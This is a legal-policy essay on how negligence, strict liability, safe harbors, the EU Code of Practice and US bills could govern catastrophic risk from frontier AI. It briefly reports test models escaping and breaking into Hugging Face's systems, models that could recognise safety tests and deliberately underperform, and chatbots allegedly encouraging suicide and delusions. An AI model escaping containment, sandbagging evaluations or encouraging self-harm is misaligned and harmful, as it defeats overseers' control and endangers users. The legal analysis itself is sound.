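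The investigation also raises a fairness problem that Wyndham did not properly argue. A law can be unconstitutionally vague if it has so little content that it encourages seriously discriminatory enforcement, even if the company had some warning. Walker reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI firms of frightening the public to win rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. Neither statement shows that the FTC is treating Anthropic unfairly, and serious incidents are an ordinary reason to investigate. But a developer accused under a broad standard would have a motive to make this vagueness argument.

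Anthropic also said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Curi. *LabMD* suggests that if the FTC ordered such changes over Anthropic's objection, it would have to specify them.

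## How negligence law weighs precautions against risk

Negligence law applies to frontier developers without any new statute. The Eleventh Circuit identified it as the policy behind the FTC's case against LabMD. Judges have developed an explicit formula for deciding whether someone should have taken a particular precaution. The formula works well enough in cases about barges and hotel passwords, but applying it to a catastrophe requires a probability that nobody can measure.

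### What an injured person has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements:

- duty: the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care;
- breach: the defendant took less care than the duty required;
- causation: that failure caused the harm;
- damage: the person suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that defendants seldom dispute duty, the first element of negligence, because modern courts recognize a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others. To decide whether a defendant breached that duty, a jury compares the defendant with a reasonably prudent person doing the same work. Choi expects courts to require AI engineers to know the techniques in common use, but not to adopt new research that isn't yet established practice. Much of frontier safety work is research of this kind, so this limit could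 excuse developers from adopting much of it, though a developer that had invented a technique could hardly claim not to know about it.

Damage normally means physical injury or harm to property. Courts often reject claims for purely financial losses, such as lost profits. Risky conduct alone is not enough for negligence liability. As Choi points out, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue him for negligence. A developer that took reckless risks with a dangerous model but caused no damage would likewise owe no compensation.

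### The *Anna C* and the Hand formula

On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied outside her. Two men from a tug checked her mooring lines, but did it badly, and all six barges drifted down the river. A tanker's propeller made a hole near the bottom of the *Anna C*. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the bargee, the man who looked after her, had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody knew she was leaking and she sank.

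The barge's owner sued the companies responsible for the tug, which answered that the owner had been careless too. In Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of cases about absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depended on three things that change with the circumstances: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable if he omits a precaution and

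B < P × L

In other words, the owner should take a precaution that costs less than the loss it can be expected to avoid. Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so the owner should compare the cost of the precaution with the reduction in expected loss.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that P was high because the harbor was crowded with wartime traffic and tugs were constantly moving barges in the short January days. He counted more than wages in B, because a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes and the barge must not be his "prison". The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the man had an excuse. This bargee had been away for 21 hours and had invented a story to explain it. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

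### A $20 million safeguard

Suppose a frontier model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of harm, with deaths and injuries converted into money. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance, cutting the expected loss to other people from $100 million a year to $50 million. Because the $50 million reduction exceeds the safeguard's cost, reasonable care requires it. If the catastrophe would do only $10 billion of harm, the safeguard would reduce the expected loss by only $5 million a year, and the developer may leave it out.

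The result is just as sensitive to the probability. If the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the safeguard again saves only $5 million. The break-even point is 1 in 2,500, and competent experts could easily disagree about whether the chance is above or below it. Experience would not show who was right, because ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99 percent likely if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000 and 99.9 percent likely if it were 1 in 10,000. The safeguard's effect is also a guess. If it cut the original 1 in 1,000 risk by a tenth instead of a half, it would save $10 million and fail the test.

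To apply the formula, a court would need to know how much one missing safeguard increased the risk from one developer's model. Public statements by the companies' leaders do not provide that number. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four advocacy groups brought against five frontier developers, cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about 25 percent for the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", but that estimate is about AI as a whole.

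The formula is most useful when a precaution is cheap. A safeguard that cost $200,000 and halved the chance of a $100 billion harm would be worth buying if that chance were above 1 in 250,000. Nobody needed a careful estimate of P to see that Wyndham's hotels should have changed their default passwords. The formula is harder to apply to burdensome precautions, such as delaying a release for six months or making a model refuse a whole class of biology questions when nearly all the people asking are legitimate. For the refusals, B includes the value of the answers those people would have received.

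### When a whole industry is careless

When there is no reliable probability, lawyers tend to argue about what other companies do. Hand had dealt with that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another case about tugs. Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing when they were caught in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither had a working radio receiver, which would have let the crew hear the storm warnings and take shelter. Tug owners did not generally supply receivers, but Hand's court held the owners liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but said that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available, cheap device, and that courts ultimately decide what care is required.

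In *Carroll Towing*, Hand cited an 1843 decision that held a schooner liable for breaking loose in Provincetown harbor with nobody aboard, although leaving ships unattended was the custom there. But according to a later decision quoted in vLex's record of *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), courts override custom only when new technology has made the custom negligent.

Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care because it shows what companies can afford and what informed people think is worth doing. It cannot be the most the law requires, because competitors all save money if they all omit the same precaution. In practice, custom usually helps plaintiffs more than defendants. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulations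 is normally necessary but not enough to avoid liability.

A custom among frontier developers would reflect the practices of perhaps half a dozen companies, and it could change quickly. If one developer drops a burdensome commitment and the others follow, each can cite the others' conduct as evidence of reasonable care. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a plaintiff can answer that all of them were careless, but she would still need evidence that the abandoned precaution justified its burden, which again raises the problem of estimating P.

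Choi suggests that the law might do better to defer to custom, as it does for doctors and lawyers. A doctor who follows an accepted minority school of medicine has taken due care, even if most other doctors disagree. He argues that AI practices are changing too fast for a single standard. Deference, he says, would still require experts to testify about what the custom is and would still catch obviously unacceptable conduct. This may be right for a hospital's diagnostic software, but for catastrophic risk it would give the companies whose conduct is in question too much power to define adequate care. The people a catastrophe would hurt have also mostly not chosen to rely on those companies the way a patient chooses a doctor.

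### The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is one of the bills competing to set a national standard. It defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a frontier model outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The bill would use this definition to license private assessors and judge their work. Unlike the three state laws, it sets a level that safeguards must reach, but that level may be very low.

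Suppose the same model brings benefits worth $2 billion a year. If its "level of catastrophic risk" means its expected loss, the model passes both with the safeguard, when that loss is $50 million, and without it, when the loss is $100 million. On this literal reading, the developer could omit a $20 million precaution that would reduce the expected loss by $50 million. The model would keep passing until the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe reached 1 in 50.

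| Yearly chance of harm without the safeguard | Size of harm | Expected loss the safeguard avoids | Does Hand's formula require the $20 million safeguard? | Does the model pass the literal benefit test without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $5 million | No | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $5 million | No | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $50 million | Yes | Yes |
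| 1 in 30 | $100 billion | About $1.7 billion | Yes | No |

The literal test amounts to applying Hand's formula to a single precaution, not releasing the model. The burden of that precaution is the loss of the model's benefits, so a very useful model passes easily, and the more useful the model, the more avoidable risk its developer may leave in place. The test would be effective against a dangerous model that wasn't very useful, but frontier developers have little reason to build one.

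The word "ensure" in the definition could also mean that mitigation must make the result hold even on a pessimistic estimate. If experts thought the chance might be as high as 1 in 30, the expected loss would be about $3.3 billion without the safeguard, which is more than the model's benefits, and about $1.7 billion with it, so the developer would need the safeguard. The text reasonably supports this reading, but it requires the safeguard only when the pessimistic estimate is very high. At 1 in 100, the model would pass without it.

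An assessor could also give a catastrophe extra weight because of its size. Many people would accept this, since losing a city is worse than losing the same amount of money in small accidents. The bill says to take probability and magnitude "into consideration", which does not have to mean multiplying them. But it does not say how much extra weight to give, so two assessors could reach opposite results on the same evidence.

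The reading that makes the most economic sense would apply Hand's formula by comparing the model with a safer version of itself. Leaving out the safeguard gains $20 million but adds $50 million of expected loss, so the developer must include it. However, this reading has the least support in the text, because the definition refers to the benefits of the model as a whole and does not mention the cost of mitigation. The bill's definition of an assessment does not support it either, since it requires assessors to judge the adequacy of safeguards by the same acceptable levels.

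A court would probably adopt the literal reading. Congress could fix the problem by adding that mitigation is unacceptable if the developer has left out an available safeguard that would reduce expected harm by more than its cost. It could keep the existing test as a second requirement, for models that remain too dangerous even with every reasonable safeguard.

### Judging a risk after the flood

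A jury in a negligence case has to estimate P as it looked before the accident, knowing that the accident happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well people can do this. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a slide show about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city's only reason to keep an operator on duty in winter was to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to jam beneath it and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Following Hand's formula, the researchers told participants that the precaution was reasonable only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 percent.

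One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other two heard the same witnesses at a trial, after the city had chosen not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both trial groups had to judge the city's decision by the information available when it was made. In one, the judge also warned participants about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out.

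| Group | Share who thought the operator was a required precaution |
|---|---|
| Planning hearing, before any flood | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Trial, after the flood | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| Trial, with the warning about hindsight | 56.0% (14 of 25) |

Most people at the trials found the city negligent for a choice that three quarters of the people at the hearing would have made, and the warning made almost no difference. The participants were students deciding alone, not jurors deliberating, and they heard nothing about the plaintiff's burden of proof. A trial may also make people more inclined to blame somebody. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that if the setting produces harsher judgments, a careful defendant is no better off. A larger uncertainty for AI is whether people would judge much smaller risks the same way, since the experiment concerned a risk of around 1 in 10 and people may think differently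 about one a hundred times smaller.

The later paper *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) describes a different jury instruction as a promising way to reduce hindsight bias. An outcome can also be evidence of how large the earlier risk was, as the law review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe had seemed equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe happened in the first year, a rational observer should then think the higher figure ten times as likely as the lower. But this is evidence of what the risk was, while negligence depends on what the developer knew or should have known. A developer that recorded its risk estimate and reasons before release would have a much better chance of getting the jury to keep those two questions separate.

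An attorney general who could enforce a duty of care before any harm occurred would avoid hindsight bias, but Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility that people underrate dangers that have not yet materialized. Their experiment cannot show whether the hearing group was too relaxed or the trial groups too harsh, but it suggests that a judge would view the same safeguards more favorably before a catastrophe than after one.

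### Causation, misuse and empty pockets

A plaintiff who proves that a developer was careless must also prove that the carelessness caused her injury. As van der Merwe and his coauthors observe, someone who loses her bank login to a criminal may never learn that AI was involved. Even if she does learn this, the developer can argue that the missing safeguard would not have prevented the loss.

Choi mentions that argument only briefly, but it could defeat many claims over partial safeguards. A plaintiff must normally show that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented her injury. In the $100 billion example, a safeguard that stopped 40 percent of such catastrophes would reduce expected losses by $40 million a year for $20 million, so the developer was careless to omit it. But the catastrophe would probably have happened even with the safeguard, so the plaintiff loses unless she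 has more specific evidence about how it happened. Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule, for example for patients who lost a chance of recovery, but a developer could omit a series of useful partial safeguards and have this defense each time.

Misuse by other people is a further obstacle. If a criminal uses a model to build a weapon, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. According to van der Merwe and his coauthors, courts now tend to accept this defense only when the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers have warned so often about bioweapons and cyberattacks that they would struggle to call either unforeseeable. But courts have protected some manufacturers, notably gun makers, from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and states could differ on AI as they do on guns.

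A developer might also blame the model's unpredictability. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that autonomous systems obscure both foreseeability and the causal link to the people behind them, particularly when one AI agent creates and directs others. Choi finds the defense much less persuasive. He argues that a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible if it could foresee the general kind of harm, even if it could not foresee exactly how it would occur. His view seems right for the incidents of 2026. In 2024, van der Merwe and his coauthors had already described a hypothetical case in which a computer worm made by a model under test escaped and damaged other people's machines. Two years later, OpenAI's test models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

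The damages for a catastrophe may also exceed everything the developer owns. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". A developer with $10 billion of assets and the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe has an expected loss from lawsuits of at most $10 million a year, so it saves money by leaving out the $20 million safeguard. This is a smaller problem for Google, which could pay a very large judgment, than for a young company. Van der Merwe and his coauthors add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider such liability unfair.

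Insurance could help, because an insurer with more money at stake would have a reason to demand safeguards. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes that government require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer they own jointly. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research. He acknowledges that insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays, and the insurer would still need some estimate of P to set its price. Developers may also be unable to buy enough cover. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

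### Strict liability or negligence

Some advocates want developers to be strictly liable for catastrophes, meaning they would have to pay however careful they had been. Courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Judges could in theory add frontier AI to these activities, but they seldom add new ones, and they usually stop applying strict liability to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it.

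The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would apply when a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or major disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. A developer that published its model's weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes from modified versions for five years. Businesses that only use a model would be exempt, and developers could not pass their liability on to them by contract.

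The institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence about design and training is inside the company. Under strict liability they would not have to, and a jury would not have to estimate P in hindsight. The developer would estimate it instead, with better information than any court. A developer able to pay damages in full would buy the $20 million safeguard because it would cut its expected liability by $50 million. It would also have a reason to look for new safeguards, whereas negligence law requires only precautions that a reasonable company would have known about. Choi objects that this works only if developers can find out how to prevent the harm at reasonable cost. If they cannot, strict liability only penalizes AI development, a result that supporters who think frontier AI is not ready for release would accept.

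The case for negligence is that general-purpose models have too many uses, and do too much good, to be treated like explosives, which carry strict liability. A developer can cause harm by releasing a model, using it internally, letting thieves copy its weights, or giving the wrong customer access, and a duty of reasonable care covers all of these. Negligence also takes account of benefits that the developer cannot charge for. If a model helps a university find a drug, most of the value goes to patients. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the catastrophic harm while collecting only part of the benefit, so it might withhold a model that would benefit the public overall. This objection to strict liability is weaker against the institute's bill than against a general rule, because the bill leaves ordinary harms to existing law.

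With the safeguard in place, the example model still has an expected loss of $50 million a year. Under negligence, the victims of a catastrophe would bear that loss because the developer was careful, while under strict liability the developer would bear it. For anyone who thinks a company should pay for the danger it imposes on strangers, this is a strong argument for strict liability, even apart from its effect on incentives.

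Strict liability, however, does not solve the problem of developers that cannot pay for all the harm they cause, and it can give them less reason than negligence does to take precautions. Take a developer with $30 billion of assets. Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts its expected payment from $30 million a year to $15 million, so the developer will not spend $20 million to save $15 million. Under negligence, a developer with the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so it saves the full $30 million and buys the safeguard. This example assumes that courts judge care accurately and that victims can prove causation, both of which are doubtful, but it shows why a strict liability law for catastrophes should come with an insurance requirement or some other guarantee of payment.

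Under one intermediate rule, a court could let a victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if an AI system did something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as theft. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers liable to injured non-users whenever the AI's conduct would have been negligent or intentional if a person had done the same. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes the bill as close to strict liability. These rules suit cases where an AI agent hacks a bank, but they fit less well when a model answers a terrorist's question, because the developer's fault is then the lack of safeguards.

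Either kind of lawsuit can discourage a developer from investigating its own models. A memo recording a suspected danger may prevent an accident, but it is strong evidence for the plaintiff if one happens. The effect is probably stronger under negligence, where the case depends on what the company knew. Frontier developers do much of the research on these risks, so this is a serious reason not to rely on liability alone and to give regulators or independent experts the power to investigate the models.

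### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

Courts have begun to hear negligence claims over AI, mostly about chatbots and individual deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a chatbot and killed himself. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case, without finding that anyone had been careless. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Daily Journal reports that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

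The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges both negligence and strict product liability, each for defective design and failure to warn. Pleading both protects them from the uncertainty over whether software is a "product." OpenAI mainly disputed causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act.

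Other cases concern people who hurt someone else, which is closer to the problem of catastrophic misuse. One followed Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit in April 2026. But he was deciding only whether a federal court should wait for a related state case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. A ruling on that argument would clarify liability for misuse more than either of the earlier decisions.

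The number of cases is growing quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints against the company on October 13 and 14, 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made false claims about safety, but Iowa has a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. California courts have combined many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding, which could eventually produce a ruling on what reasonable care requires of a chatbot maker.

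Such a ruling would give only partial guidance on catastrophic risk. A bereaved family can usually obtain the chat logs, identify the model that wrote them, and sue a company that can afford to pay. After an engineered epidemic, the survivors might not be able to do any of this.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX based their November 2026 case on California's unfair competition law instead of negligence, and they want a court order, not compensation. They allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand. If the groups win, a judge will have to decide what the companies must do to address this, and an order just to take reasonable care would invite the objection that defeated the FTC in *LabMD*.

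## How a general duty becomes specific: standards, codes and safe harbors

A developer under a general duty of care would want to know what the duty requires before a court decides a case against it. A legislature can leave technical limits out of the statute and let others supply that detail. An agency can issue guidance, a standards body can publish technical standards, and a regulator can approve a code of practice. The legislature can also create a safe harbor, which protects a company from some or all liability if it took specified steps.

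| Route | Who writes the detail | How fast it can change | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | The agency or its staff | As fast as the agency can publish | Indicates how the agency will enforce the law, but does not bind courts |
| Technical standard | Committees of outside experts, many from industry | Often years | None by itself, but a law can make compliance count as evidence or create a presumption |
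| Approved code of practice | In the EU, independent experts, with comments from companies and others | The EU reviews its AI code at least every two years | A recognized way to show compliance, but not conclusive |
| Safe harbor | The legislature, which may refer to someone else's standard | When the legislature or the standards body acts | Partial or complete protection from liability |

Guidance is the quickest way to make a general duty specific, but it gives companies the least security. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and it can amend or withdraw them as it gains experience. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will use them in enforcement.

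Technical standards can carry more weight. A developer that follows a "harmonised standard", which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. But standards can take a long time to prepare. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending partly on whether standards were ready (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). One of those duties now applies from December 2, 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

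### Ohio's data security safe harbor

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, rewards businesses for following standards that other bodies have written. When victims of a data breach sue a business for failing to take reasonable security measures, the business has a complete defense if it had a written cybersecurity program, complied with it, and "reasonably" conformed to a recognized framework. The act lists these frameworks, which include several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the international ISO 27000 series. A business that already has to follow certain federal security rules, such as a hospital, can conform to those rules instead.

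The program has to suit the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. When a standards body revises a framework, businesses have one year to conform. NIST published a major revision of its main cybersecurity framework in February 2024, so Ohio businesses that relied on it had until February 2025 to comply, and the legislature did not have to act.

The defense applies only to tort claims, so a customer can still sue for breach of contract. The business must prove that it qualifies. A business with no program does not violate the act, because the act states that it sets no minimum standard. Experts can still disagree about whether a business qualifies, because NIST's framework mostly lists results to achieve, such as controlling who can use a system, and leaves the choice of technology open. But they would at least be arguing about the same document,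 unlike the experts in the hearing that Judge Tjoflat imagined in *LabMD*.

Connecticut passed a weaker version of Ohio's law in 2021. It protects a qualifying business only from punitive damages, the extra sum a court can add as punishment, so victims can still recover their losses. This would be a better model for catastrophic AI risk than Ohio's complete defense, because it would give a careful developer some reward for following an outside standard without denying compensation to people harmed by something the standard missed.

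### Nineteen years of the Safeguards Rule

The FTC's Safeguards Rule started out general and later acquired a list of controls. It covers financial businesses other than banks, including mortgage brokers, tax preparers, and car dealers that arrange loans. The original version, issued in 2002, required a written security program appropriate to the size of the business, its activities, and the sensitivity of its customer information. The business had to put someone in charge, assess foreseeable risks, design and test safeguards against them, and oversee its suppliers, but the rule did not name any technology.

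In October 2021 the FTC voted 3 to 2 to add specific requirements. A covered business must now encrypt customer information in storage and when sending it over outside networks. It must require multi-factor authentication for anyone using its information systems, log users' activity, and normally dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer. Unless it monitors its systems continuously, it must commission a simulated attack every year and check for known weaknesses every six months. Businesses with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of these requirements. The FTC delayed the most demanding requirements until June 2023, partly because businesses could not find enough qualified security staff.

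The two dissenting commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, thought the FTC was giving up a flexible rule without good evidence that it had failed. They worried that businesses would spend money on the listed controls instead of on their own worst risks. This concern is reasonable, but the listed controls were well established. The FTC had recommended encryption to businesses since at least 2007, and it modeled its list on one that New York's financial regulator had imposed in 2017.

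The rule therefore stayed general for 19 years and became specific after the main precautions were widely known and another regulator had tried requiring them. One rule can't show how long general standards usually last, but its history suggests that agencies write down a precaution well after competent companies have adopted it, so regulators have to rely mostly on the general wording while practice is still changing.

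The general duty also survived the amendment. A business must still assess its own risks, and it can violate the rule even if it installs every listed control but ignores another obvious danger. The list is also somewhat flexible. The person in charge of security can approve in writing an equally secure alternative to multi-factor authentication, and can approve other effective protections where encryption is infeasible.

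Nineteen years would be far too long to wait for a list of AI safety requirements, but a list written too early might require a safety test that later models can recognize and deliberately underperform on. A legislature could reduce both problems by keeping the general duty and requiring an agency to review the list on a fixed schedule.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act already imposes a general duty on the companies with the most advanced models. Article 55 requires them to provide adequate cybersecurity and to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out a way to meet these duties. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, which took nine months and included several rounds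 of comments from companies, researchers and civil society.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the lead drafters state that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the act's threshold of 10^25 operations, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to exempt models well behind the frontier. Otherwise, a code meant for a few very large companies could burden many smaller ones.

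For each of the main risks, the developer sets its own tiers based on what its models can do. A tier for biological weapons, for example, might begin where a model could give a novice substantial help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. The developer describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its current models.

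The US state laws require developers to describe something similar. The EU code also requires the developer to justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. The developer must add a safety margin, because tests may fail to bring out a model's full abilities and users may find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has taken measures to make the risk acceptable. Before release, it must send the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

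The code also separates the questions of compliance and adequacy, which the state laws combine. At least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to suspect a problem, a developer must assess whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework is appropriate for the risks. This is still a self-assessment, but the developer must give the AI Office the unredacted framework, so a regulator can compare the company's reasoning with its plans.

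The code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. One developer might tolerate a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 1,000, and each could write a serious-looking justification. Daily trading volumes showed that Merrill Lynch's limits were too high, but the AI Office has no comparable data, so the requirement to justify the tiers will be effective only to the extent that the office can challenge weak justifications.

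### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

The code's glossary defines an appropriate measure as one that is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating the risk. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. "State of the art" goes beyond best practice to the forefront of research, governance and technology. Samwald and colleagues write that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless the developer can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced.

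These definitions partly solve the problem with industry custom. If every developer dropped the same expensive precaution, best practice might decline, but the state of the art would not. The code requires state-of-the-art methods for testing models, working out how they could cause harm, and estimating the risk. This is probably stricter than negligence law, since Choi expects courts to require only techniques in common use.

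The standard can also rise without anyone amending the code. But people may disagree about which methods are at the forefront, particularly when companies keep their best ones secret, and the newest method is not always the most reliable. A developer must record why it chose a method and show the AI Office its reasons on request, which lets the office examine the choice but does not settle which method is better.

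The code is much more specific about security, where practice is more mature. A developer must defend against at least insiders and outside criminals, whom the code describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the attack. An appendix lists security measures, and a developer that departs from one must use an alternative that achieves the same objective. The code combines a list for fairly ordinary security problems with a general standard for less familiar risks, much as the Safeguards Rule has done since 2021.

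### What a signature is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In May 2026, Christoph identified Meta as the most prominent large developer that had not signed.

Signing the code gives a developer an easier way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission focuses on whether signatories adhere to the code, and it may reduce a fine because of what they have done under it. Other developers must show that their own measures satisfy the act, for example by comparing them with the code item by item, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The code is not a safe harbor. It states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and it does not create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised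 standard would.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may withdraw from the code at any time, and the Commission will invite them to sign any updated version, so they could refuse a stricter one. But a developer that withdrew would still have its duties under Article 55 and would have to show in another way that it met them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model (including by accessing its source code), and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, while the maximum for a violation of California's law is $1 million.

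The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers used when discussions are not enough, so fines are unlikely to be the usual response. If a developer offers to take particular steps against a systemic risk, the Commission can make those commitments legally binding. This could turn the general duty into specific obligations for one company, without the vagueness that led a court to vacate the FTC's order against LabMD.

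Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk. Uuk reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices in response. He also describes an open letter from three European organizations and researchers including Stuart Russell, who complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including safety test results. Nothing in the code prevents this, but it would require many technical staff.

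### The Illinois bill that let developers write their own safe harbor

Illinois lawmakers considered a very different arrangement in Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

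The protocol had to summarize seven subjects, including tests, thresholds, mitigations and cybersecurity, but the bill did not require any of them to be adequate. The bill also tied the protection to what the developer did before release. On a literal reading, a developer that promised to monitor its model for misuse but stopped a month after release would keep its protection, unless stopping was reckless.

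A developer that left out the $20 million safeguard that would avoid $50 million of expected harm a year would be careless under Hand's formula. Under SB 3444, the developer would still be protected if it had never promised the safeguard in its own protocol, and victims would have to prove that it acted recklessly, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Under a safe harbor like Ohio's, protection would depend on whether the outside framework included the safeguard. Outside frameworks can be weak too, especially if the industry dominates the committee that writes them, but a single developer could not lower the standard by editing its own document.

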